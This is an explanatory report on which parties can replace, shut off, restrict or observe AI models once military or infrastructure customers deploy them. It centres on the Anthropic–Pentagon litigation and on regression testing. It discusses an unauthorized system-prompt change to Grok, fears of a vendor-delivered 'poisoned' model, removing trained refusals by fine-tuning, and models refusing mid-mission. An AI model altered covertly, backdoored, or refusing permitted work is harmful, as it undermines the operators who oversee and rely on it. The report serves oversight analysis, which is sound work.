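# Who can update, disable or modify an AI system after a military or infrastructure customer has deployed it

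## What can be changed in an AI system after deployment

Armed forces and the operators of power grids, railways and water systems buy AI systems from commercial companies, which often remain involved after the systems are in use. The company may be able to install a new version, cut off access, block some kinds of request or read the logs. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Pentagon went to court in a dispute that was partly about such powers.

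A military staff might use a language model, a program trained on text to answer requests in ordinary language, to summarize intelligence reports. For months the summaries might include notes on how reliable each source is, and then the notes might disappear. The staff may be neither able nor allowed to change the system to restore them. Who is able and who is allowed depends first on where the fault lies, because a deployed system has several parts and different people have access to each.

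### The parts of a deployed system

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic, regulatory and technical definitions and proposes a stricter use of "model", a word people often apply to the whole product. Under its definitions, a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses those parameters. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

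Engineers usually call a model's trained parameters its weights. These numbers determine how the model responds, and anyone who has them can run it. Four other parts also help determine the behavior of a fielded system (one that its customer has put into operational use).

| Part | What it is | What changing it does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | Can alter any answer, including answers on subjects nobody meant to touch |
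| Standing instructions | Text that the system adds to every request, also called a system prompt | Alters emphasis, tone or rules across all requests |
| Safety layers | Filters or monitors around the model that check requests or answers | Blocks what used to pass, or lets through what used to stop |
| Tool permissions | The other software that the model may operate, such as a search engine or a mail system | Adds or removes actions the system can take |
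| Connected data | Documents and databases that the system consults | Changes the facts in the answers while the weights stay the same |

Any of these could explain the missing notes. New weights may produce shorter summaries, or someone may have added an instruction to keep them brief. A filter may treat descriptions of sources as sensitive and remove them. The system may have lost permission to open the file of reliability ratings, or the file may be out of date.

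An AI system can stop working well even after the customer has frozen every part of it, because the data it receives can change. For example, incoming reports may take on a new format that the model handles badly. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use the term "drift" for the loss of accuracy that occurs when a model processes data unlike its training data.

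### Vendor, integrator and customer

The vendor develops and supplies the model, and the customer is the armed force or infrastructure operator that uses it. Often an integrator, a contractor or cloud provider, builds the model into a larger system and delivers that system to the customer. Claude, for instance, reached classified users through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and through a platform made by the data analytics company Palantir, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*.

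Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a command and control platform that the US military uses for targeting, and licenses it to the military. The platform includes models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. In an opinion piece, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue from this case that the military largely rents its AI and so has limited capacity to control it. Under this arrangement, an officer who complains about a model's summaries will probably reach Palantir first, and Palantir can rewrite its own standing instructions to the model much more easily than it can alter another company's model.

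The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) noted in its guidance on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), that federal agencies commonly buy through resellers, integrators and platform operators. In those cases, OMB said, the potential for direct changes to the product depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the intermediary. OMB also told agencies they may ask a seller who did not develop the model to disclose what it has added, such as classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning or filters. An agency that does not ask may not know whether a given answer came from the developer's model or the seller's additions. The guidance does not bind national security systems, though OMB encouraged its use there.

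The division of roles can also determine who is responsible for a fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the chatbot application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because the components they had added led the model to generate the material.

In infrastructure, the supplier of the industrial equipment is also involved. Some control devices now come with AI built in, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that these may need an internet connection to function. A utility can therefore come to depend on an AI vendor it did not choose.

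### Four powers, and the right to use them

A vendor may keep four powers over a fielded system:

- to replace it, by installing other weights or software in place of what the customer accepted;
- to shut it off, by ending access or disabling the customer's copy;
- to restrict what it does, for example by adding a filter, removing a tool or training the model to decline certain requests;
- to observe its use, by reading requests, answers or logs.

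The powers overlap in practice. A replacement model may decline requests that the old one accepted, which the user experiences as a restriction. Shazhaev (2026), in *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?*, argues that even a slight tightening of a vendor's rules can break a workflow overnight, but cites no case of this. Observation does not change the system, but a vendor that cannot see how its model behaves in the field will often have no reason to use the other three powers.

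Vendors need not be the only ones who can update, disable or modify a deployed AI system. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise infrastructure operators to negotiate for some of this control. They recommend that operators specify when AI features can be disabled, keep the ability to disable them, and ask whether a product can run on their own premises without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

Each power raises a technical question, whether a party has the access and skill to exercise it, and a legal one, whether the law, a contract or an organization's own rules permit it to. A party may be able to make a change without being permitted to, or the reverse. On May 14, 2025, someone who had the ability but not the permission altered the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called this an "unauthorized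 modification" in a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the change circumvented the company's review process for prompts and that xAI reversed it.

Anthropic, by contrast, told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, the company has no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This is the company's own account, given as a party to the case. Its usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may not do with its models, rules out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If the account is accurate, Anthropic could object to a forbidden use it learned about but could not stop it by technical means.

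### Sustainment and vendor lock

Long before they bought language models, armed forces faced the difference between being able to change a system and having the right to change it. Keeping a fielded weapon working through repair, parts, software updates and support is called sustainment. For software, this means correcting defects and adapting the program as equipment and threats change. Whoever does the work needs the design information and the legal right to use it. According to the law-firm blog Crowell Trade Secrets Trends, the US government holds such rights in two categories, technical data and computer software. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the Pentagon generally buys only some of the rights to what its contractors create, although it needs them for maintenance. This can lead to vendor lock, in which a customer depends on one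 supplier because no one else has the data, rights or skills to maintain or replace a system. For example, Military Times' *Navy cannibalizing materiel for spare parts, watchdog says* (2025) reports that maintainers of the F/A-18 fighter took certain cables out of grounded aircraft after trying for years and failing to obtain the data rights for them from the prime contractor.

AI customers can also become locked in, partly through habit. The Pentagon allowed six months to remove Claude from its classified networks, but Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer.

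The usual remedy for vendor lock is less effective for a trained model. A depot that receives a radar's source code and documentation, with a license to modify them, has most of what it needs to fix a defect, but a customer that receives a model's weights and a license has much less of what it needs.

### Why holding a copy is not enough

A language model has no line of code telling it to print a source's reliability, as ordinary software would, so a programmer can't restore that behavior by finding and replacing a missing instruction. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while a training program adjusts its weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Further training on selected examples and feedback then shapes how the model responds. No one writes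 a rule for handling doubtful sources, and whatever serves as that rule is stored in weights that also contribute to other answers.

A customer with a copy of a model can run it, duplicate it and keep it unchanged, and still be unable to tell how it produces its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from a network's internals. A review of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), found the work largely confined to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that, for infrastructure operators, the difficulty of understanding a model's workings makes errors harder to diagnose and correct, and recovery slower.

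Experiments published in November 2026 make this less absolute. They tested weight-space programming, in which an AI agent inspects a network's weights and edits them directly, without training. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) had an agent plant two or three faults in each of 42 small networks, then gave other agents 25 minutes to restore performance. Each agent's score was the share of lost performance it recovered, so a classifier that had fallen from 71% accuracy to 12% and then risen to 49% counted as 63% recovered. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% on average, while most recovered between 10% and 38%. Progress was fast, as no model released before September 2026 had repaired more than one of the 42 networks.

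The military staff face a harder problem than the agents in that test did. The largest network tested had 230 million weights, far fewer than a leading commercial language model. The researchers also chose faults that an agent could reverse exactly, and they told each agent what score a sound network of the same design reaches. A customer whose model writes poor summaries may have no sound version to use as a target, and the model's fault shows only on real reports.

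In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a range of repair tasks on small networks. It passed all 59 tasks in which the weights alone determined the right answer, but only 25 of the 79 in which success depended on how the network behaved on real data that the agent had not seen. The later GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks across the benchmark, so these figures may soon be out of date.

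Correcting one behavior without changing others is also difficult. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could make specific changes to a language model with 4 billion weights, such as updating one fact or avoiding one word. The top-ranked agent raised the number of correct responses on the target tests from 104 to 284 out of 551, but it also spoiled 66 of 2,288 control answers that had been right before. No agent got the model to answer in a structured data format by default.

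An edit can also look successful and fail on new questions. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI agent's edit to a model with 9 billion weights that raised its mathematics score by almost 30 percentage points on the questions the agent used while editing. On new questions the score fell slightly, and the agent discarded the edit. It kept the original weights in six of 16 attempts. Direct repair by the customer is becoming conceivable, at least for small models, but it is not yet reliable enough to be the basis for maintaining a deployed system. The agents that do it best are commercial products, so a customer who used one to avoid relying on the original vendor would then rely on the agent's vendor.

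The established way to alter a trained model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. For the intelligence summaries, these would be reports paired with summaries that handle the sources properly. The customer needs a license that allows the change, and either the weights or a service through which the vendor trains the model for it. It also needs suitable computers and people who can prepare the examples and judge the results. Fine-tuning requires much less than pre-training, and researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For a classified task, people with the right clearances would have to write or check the examples.

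Fine-tuning a model to correct one fault can also change its other behavior. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* points out that feedback on a narrow set of cases can generalize in unintended ways. A model that learns to flag doubtful sources might start to hedge about sound ones, or get worse at an unrelated task. Engineers call it a regression when a new version gets something wrong that the earlier one did correctly. The customer can find regressions only by retesting the model on its other work.

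For that reason, it often makes sense to change something outside the weights first. The staff or its integrator can add a standing instruction that the model state each source's reliability. Or they can have ordinary software copy the rating from the database into every summary, which does not depend on the model.

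## How hosting decides what the vendor can still do

Whether the staff can add such an instruction themselves, and whether the vendor could remove it, depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on and who administers them. Contracts also matter, but a customer is better protected if the vendor has no connection to the system than if the customer has only the vendor's promise not to touch it. Most military and infrastructure customers use one of four arrangements.

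### On the vendor's computers

Most people who use a language model use a hosted one, which the vendor runs on computers it controls and the customer reaches over a network. The customer never receives the weights. The vendor's computers pass every request through any filters the vendor has set up, then run the model and send back its answer.

A vendor that hosts the model can replace it by sending requests to a new version, and the customer may notice only that the answers have changed. Vendors often let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, but they decide when to retire it. A vendor can also cut a customer off by closing its account. In a statement on its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it had barred companies tied to China's ruling party from using Claude, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue.

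The vendor can block a single request just as easily. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The vendor can normally see prompts too, because its computers have to process the text. It still has this ability even if a contract requires it to delete prompts quickly or forbids its staff to read them.

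Rules that suit the general public can hinder specialists. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and the agency could not lift the restriction alone. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with partner companies and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The district court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

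A customer can always stop using a hosted model. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the General Services Administration announced the same day that it was suspending the company's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies. The Office of Personnel Management also blocked access to Claude. Either side can end such an arrangement within hours, but the customer cannot keep using the model if the vendor withdraws it.

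### In a government cloud that the vendor operates

Many agencies want a hosted model but don't want their data on machines shared with other customers. A government cloud gives them separate machines, with stricter rules on security and on who may work there. If the vendor's own engineers operate the model in that cloud, they can still install a new version, suspend an account or change a filter.

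When a system runs in the government's part of a cloud, the vendor may have to change it more slowly. The contract or the cloud's security rules may require notice or approval before a significant change, and only certain employees may have permission to log in. Prompts may stay inside the government's part of the cloud, where the vendor's operators could read them only with permission. These rules do limit people who have access, but someone could break them or make an exception.

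To find out whether the vendor has administrator access, a buyer has to ask who can log in as an administrator, because security certifications cover how well a cloud protects data, not who runs it. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude for data at "FedRAMP High" and "Impact Levels 4 and 5", which the district court described as the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Two services could hold the same certification while the vendor administers one and a cloud company administers the other. The vendor might then have all four powers over the first service and none over the second.

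### A static copy on a classified network

A static deployment is a fixed copy of a model that runs where the vendor cannot reach it. It changes only when the customer installs another copy. The Pentagon has used Claude in this way since March 2025, through Anthropic's partner platforms. It uses Claude Gov, the versions for national security customers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the company trained these models to handle classified material, which the commercial versions may refuse to work with.

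The choice of cloud provider strongly influenced which model reached the Pentagon's classified networks. In February 2026, Claude was one of only two large generative models available on them. A defense official quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* said one reason was that Claude was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's joint cloud program. Rival companies had built their models around other clouds and chips.

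According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role in deploying a Claude Gov model ends once it supplies the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model, and it goes into use once the Pentagon approves it. From then on, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or read the prompts.

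Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard only gives each prompt a risk score and records it. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior. Anthropic's usage policy is therefore only a contractual limit on these networks.

To change a Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces the old, although it can do this by fine-tuning rather than starting from nothing. It cannot send a small correction, as a phone maker might send a security patch. Even when the change is small, the Pentagon receives a different model and has to decide whether to install it.

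"Static" applies only to the weights. Palantir or another integrator can still change the standing instructions, the tools or the connected data, which will change the answers. The model also keeps whatever refusals it learned in training. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, expressed a related fear in February 2026. Defense One quoted him imagining that during a mission "the model itself learns what you're trying to do… and it stops working."

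A static model's weights do not change as people use it, but it can still refuse a request if the text indicates a kind of task it was trained to decline. This could happen in the middle of a mission without anyone at Anthropic knowing. The vendor trains the model to refuse such tasks before delivery, so cutting the connection afterwards does not remove that influence.

### The "kill switch" claim

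Michael made a stronger claim in a memorandum he wrote on March 2, 2026, which the Pentagon used to justify designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate a system through what is supplied for it. He argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behavior during military operations. In a March 17 court declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

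A week later, Michael's declaration of March 24 left out the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. When the two sides later asked the court to decide the case without a trial, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to the deployed model was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). They now argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. The district court, which ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27, treated the change as a concession that the fear of interference during operations was unfounded.

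The technical account behind that ruling comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the judge did not send an engineer to inspect the system. But the government submitted nothing that contradicted Ramasamy, though it was in a good position to do so because the Pentagon and its contractors run the computers in question. It even relied on his description of how the Pentagon tests models. The Pentagon had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any. All this makes the account fairly strong evidence about Claude Gov as the Pentagon had it in 2026, though not about other vendors' deployments.

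In a parallel case, the federal appeals court in Washington asked both sides in April whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reprinted in part. The government contested the point with a declaration from Michael, which listed ways he believed the company could still affect a model after delivery. Anthropic replied, in the brief that denied any "kill switch", that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to change a running model.

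The same reply acknowledged one possible route, in which Anthropic engineers with security clearances would work on a deployed model for the Pentagon, with its permission and under its oversight. The customer can close this route by denying access. The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

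Anthropic still decides what goes into the next version, and it could decline to supply one. If it did, the copy already on the network would keep running, but it would fall behind newer models and its faults would remain. Any supplier of a static model has this leverage, which works more slowly than a kill switch.

### Weights that the customer holds

Some customers hold the model's weights themselves, either because they licensed a private copy or because they downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for others to run. If the customer runs the model on its own computers, with no link to the developer, the developer cannot replace it, shut it off, block a request or see a prompt. The license may forbid certain uses, and the developer could sue over a breach, but the model would keep working during the lawsuit.

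A customer that has the model's files and the right to modify them can also do more than it could with a static copy run by a cloud company. It can fine-tune the model for its own work, and further training can weaken or remove refusals that the developer put in. Armed forces have a practical reason to want this freedom. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* points out that the Pentagon needs AI systems that perform well on the day of purchase and can be modified and upgraded later.

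Owning the device that contains a model may give the customer little control over the model. A drone or a protective relay in a substation might carry its own small model so that it works without a network. The customer then holds the weights, but the manufacturer may have encrypted them. The manufacturer needs physical access to the device to change or disable the model, unless it has kept a channel for remote updates or designed the device to check its license online periodically. Either connection can give it some of the same powers as a company that hosts a model.

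If the manufacturer bought the model from another company, the manufacturer probably holds any power to update, disable or modify the system remotely, and the model's developer may not know where its model is used.

| Arrangement | Can the vendor replace the model? | Can it shut the model off? | Can it block a request? | Can it see prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a contract may restrict this |
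| Government cloud that the vendor operates | Yes, perhaps after government approval | Yes | Yes | Possibly, through staff with permission |
| Static deployment on a classified network (Claude Gov) | No, it can only offer a new version | No | No, but trained refusals remain | No |
| Weights on the customer's own computers | No | No | No, but trained refusals remain unless the customer removes them | No |
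| Weights inside equipment | Only through an update channel | Only through a remote link or license check | Only through a remote link, but trained refusals remain | Only if the device sends them back |

A product can fall into more than one row. A field device might answer simple requests with its own model and send difficult ones to a hosted model. The vendor could then see and block only the difficult ones.

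### The same fault in all four arrangements

Suppose an army staff uses a model to summarize field reports. An analyst notices that when a report gives the locations of a friendly unit and a target, the summary sometimes swaps them. The fault is in the model's weights. The steps needed to fix it depend on who controls each part of the system.

Under every hosting arrangement, the staff should first stop taking locations from the summaries and go back to the original reports. They can do this without help from anyone outside the army, but the time it takes grows with the number of reports they rely on the model to read.

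If the vendor hosts the model, the staff send it an example. The vendor's engineers run the same request, see the swap and search the logs for other cases, if the contract allows it. By evening they might have restored the previous version, provided it lacks the fault, or added a filter that holds back any summary with two locations in it. A lasting correction takes longer, because the vendor has to fine-tune the model and check that nothing else has got worse. The vendor controls the timing, and the staff can do little except press for a quick answer. Other customers may share the model and be content with it as it is. The correction may also bring other changes that the staff have had no chance to test.

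In a government cloud, the vendor's engineers take much the same steps on a separate copy of the system. They may need a colleague with the right permissions to look at the prompts, and a government security official to approve the change. If the contract provides for emergency changes, they could still install the filter on Monday. Otherwise they have to wait for the approval. The vendor may already have corrected the fault for its commercial customers, but the army's copy will still have it until someone installs the corrected version in the government cloud.

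On the classified network, the vendor can't see when something goes wrong. The staff tell the integrator about the fault, and it can act before the vendor does. It can have ordinary software copy the locations directly from the report, or go back to an earlier copy of the model if one is still installed and approved. To correct the weights, the vendor first has to reproduce the fault, but the report that revealed it is classified. Someone with a clearance must therefore write an unclassified example that produces the same swap, unless the Pentagon lets the vendor's cleared engineers work on its system. The vendor then trains a corrected model. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test it, the Pentagon approves it, and the operators install it, so any of these organizations can delay the fix.

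The best available guide to the time involved is an estimate for a bigger job, replacing the model altogether. In February 2026, sources told Defense One that the Pentagon could take three months or longer, and perhaps twelve months or more, to replace Claude with a comparable tool on its classified networks. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the model, work out again how to share data with the intelligence agencies in real time, and confirm that the replacement worked as expected. A corrected version of the same model should avoid most of the first two tasks, since it would run on the same cloud and could take the same inputs, but operators would still have to confirm that it worked as expected.

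All this assumes that the vendor wants to help and that the customer wants its help. The Pentagon allowed six months for removing Claude. If an analyst had found a dangerous fault in it during that time, correcting the weights would have required a new model from Anthropic, the company the Pentagon was expelling. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services in the meantime, but a customer can hardly count on the best work of a supplier it is expelling.

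If the army holds the weights on its own computers, it can correct the model without waiting for the vendor, but it may have nobody to ask for help. Its engineers can start fine-tuning the model the week they find a fault, if they have the necessary examples, computers and license. They then have to check for themselves whether the correction has damaged anything else. The developer of an open-weight model might publish a corrected version, but it may have no obligation to do so, and the army would still have to obtain, check and install it. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can do this work.

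When a model runs inside equipment, such as the terminals of several hundred vehicles, a manufacturer that kept an update channel can send a correction to every vehicle within reach of a network. Without that channel, technicians have to update the terminals one by one, perhaps when each vehicle comes in for maintenance. If the manufacturer has also encrypted the weights, the army's technicians cannot correct the model even with the vehicle in their workshop.

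The vendor might also find the fault first, for instance through another customer's complaint. It could then correct a hosted model before the army staff knew of the danger. With the classified network, it would have to warn the Pentagon, and it could not tell whether the model there had already confused a friendly unit with a target. The developer of an open-weight model might not know that the army was using it.

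## How updates are delivered, tested and checked for hidden behavior

Suppose the vendor has trained a corrected model that no longer swaps the locations of friendly units and targets. Before an analyst on a classified network can use the model, it has to pass through several organizations, and almost all of them can block it.

### From the training run to the analyst's screen

After training, the vendor is the first to test the new version, and it may hold that version back if the correction has damaged something else.

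The integrator then has to fit the new model into its platform. It wrote its standing instructions and connecting software for the old model, and a small change in the form of the answers can break them. If the new model writes map coordinates in a different format, for example, the software that plots them may fail. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of different versions of Claude, in which one wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python and another wrapped its output in extra data. An integrator that finds such a problem can keep offering the old version until it has adapted its software.

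Next, security officials decide whether the changed system may run on the government's network. On the Pentagon's classified networks, each new Claude model needs its own approval. In a government cloud, the vendor may need less permission than before. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used to require providers to request approval before a significant change. Since February 2026, they have been able to choose a notification process instead, according to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026).

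The new process sorts changes by how much they affect the service. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* counts a repair as routine if it replaces a faulty component with "a better version of the exact same thing". A transformative change alters the service's risk profile or needs significant new design and testing. A retrained model hardly fits the routine category, but a provider might reasonably classify it as adaptive, the middle category, rather than transformative. The choice matters because a FedRAMP draft of the rules required providers to consult agencies in advance about transformative changes but not about adaptive ones. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2025) expects the agency officials who authorize a service to account for the risk that its provider will change it. An agency that wants to be able to stop a new model in a government cloud should probably include that right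 in its contract.

Acceptance testing, in which a military customer tries out a new version before putting it into use, is the customer's best chance to refuse it. For Claude Gov, testers write prompts that imitate real work and compare the model's answers with answers from earlier models and from people, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

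Replacing a model can be quick, but the approvals take longer. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in the same article that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months.

Users also have to adjust. Analysts who have worked with a model for months know which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that, after a switch, people will go on checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Even a corrected version of the same model can make new mistakes. Commanders can limit the damage by giving the new version to a few analysts first, or by running both versions on the same reports for a while.

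If the new version performs poorly and the old one is still available, the staff can switch back, but this does not undo what the new version has already done. For example, a summary in which it swapped two locations stays in the files until someone notices the error.

In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, the Pentagon told its chief digital and AI office to ensure that vendors can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The memorandum made this "a primary procurement criterion", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The Pentagon calls this goal "AI model parity", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Thirty days is plenty of time to install a model, but testers would have to choose carefully what to test.

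### Why a better average can hide regressions

Testers often sum up a model's performance as an average, such as the share of cases it gets right. That figure can rise while the model gets worse at something the customer needs. Suppose the army tries both versions on the same 10,000 reports. The old model summarizes 9,500 of them correctly and the new one 9,600, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. Comparing the two versions report by report gives a less comfortable picture:

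| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new model corrected 300 of the old model's errors but made 200 new ones on reports that the old model had handled correctly. Engineers call these new errors negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all cases, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Negative flips make up half of the new model's 400 errors, and they occur where an experienced analyst has least reason to look for them. They may also be concentrated in one type of report. If most of the 200 involve reports with two locations, the staff should refuse the update even though it makes fewer errors overall.

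*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses a different denominator, the number of cases that the old model got right, which would make the army's rate 2.1%. The paper compares older and newer versions in five pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on a set of short programming problems, the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 that the old versions had solved. Some regressions were on simple questions. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one version of the Chinese model Qwen answered "blue whale" and its successor answered "howler monkey".

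Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would warn of a flip before anyone relied on the answer. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, but on programming and harder mathematics, comparing how the two versions rated the same answer often helped. No signal worked best for every task and every update. They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the clearest success this raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but elsewhere the old model's mistakes on requests the new model would have answered correctly largely cancelled the gains. The method also requires access to the models' internal calculations, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

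Some apparent flips are due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. To allow for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 exam questions to Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3. By Cacioli's measure, Qwen 3 did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. However, shuffling the version labels at random could produce as many worsened questions, so that count alone is weak evidence of real losses. The results by subject are better evidence. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, so a lawyer who chose it for its higher average accuracy would have got a model that was less accurate on legal questions.

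The models in both studies are small, but larger commercial ones regress too. Cacioli recounts that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. *ContractBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 33 tasks in three groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5, on all three groups, including a drop from 0.80 to 0.47 on one of them.

An average score can hide a drop in one area when a new model replaces an old one. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found such a drop in a test of how models respond to people who want emotional support. Across 26 matched scenarios, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on restraint in giving advice, while none of the other eight traits moved by more than 0.8 points. A customer can guard against this by scoring each important task separately and setting a minimum for each.

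### Changes under an unchanged name

Customers of a hosted model may not know there is a new version to test. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 day after day. On six of the 29 days they compared, all in September 2026, the model gave a different training cutoff date, wrote comments about 16% longer, and gave proposed political reforms lower scores. The researchers suspect that another model or configuration was running under the same name. A user of the chat interface could have noticed only by asking the model about itself.

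Vendors sometimes openly reserve the right to change which model a name refers to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how OpenAI's models respond to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The researchers tested one model through the developer interface (API), under a name ending in "latest". When they repeated the test under the same name two months later, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed.

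Developers can often request a fixed version of a hosted model, but its behavior may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a hosted model's behavior in June and August under one fixed version. At a low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and none of the August runs. The vendor also controls the software that runs the weights, and customers have no setting to freeze it, so the weights may well have stayed the same. In a static deployment, only the system's operator could make such a change.

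Asking a model the same questions at regular intervals and comparing the answers can reveal changes in its behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. A later difference counts as a change only if it exceeds that amount.

Kaplan tested this method on two small models after using harmful training examples to shift their behavior by known amounts. The shift was concentrated in particular traits, so a single overall score would have missed it. The settings mattered even more. One of the models can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If an army tests a model with reasoning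 on and then turns it off in the field to save time, the model may behave in ways its testers never saw.

### CrowdStrike and the cost of waiting

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and millions of them crashed. The file contained rules for recognizing attacks, not an AI model, but a vendor with a direct update channel could deliver a faulty model in much the same way.

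CrowdStrike sends such rules separately from new versions of Falcon to protect customers against new attacks quickly. One type of rule called for 21 pieces of information about what was happening on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because the early rules accepted anything in the 21st place. The July 19 file contained a rule that checked the 21st value, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

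CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company had tested this type of rule, but its tests, like the early rules, accepted anything in the 21st place. A separate program that checked new files before release assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Several earlier files of the same type had worked without trouble on customers' computers because none had used the missing value.

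CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it did little to help computers that were already crashing and restarting repeatedly. Microsoft put the number of crashed devices at about 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported. Many were working again within hours. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

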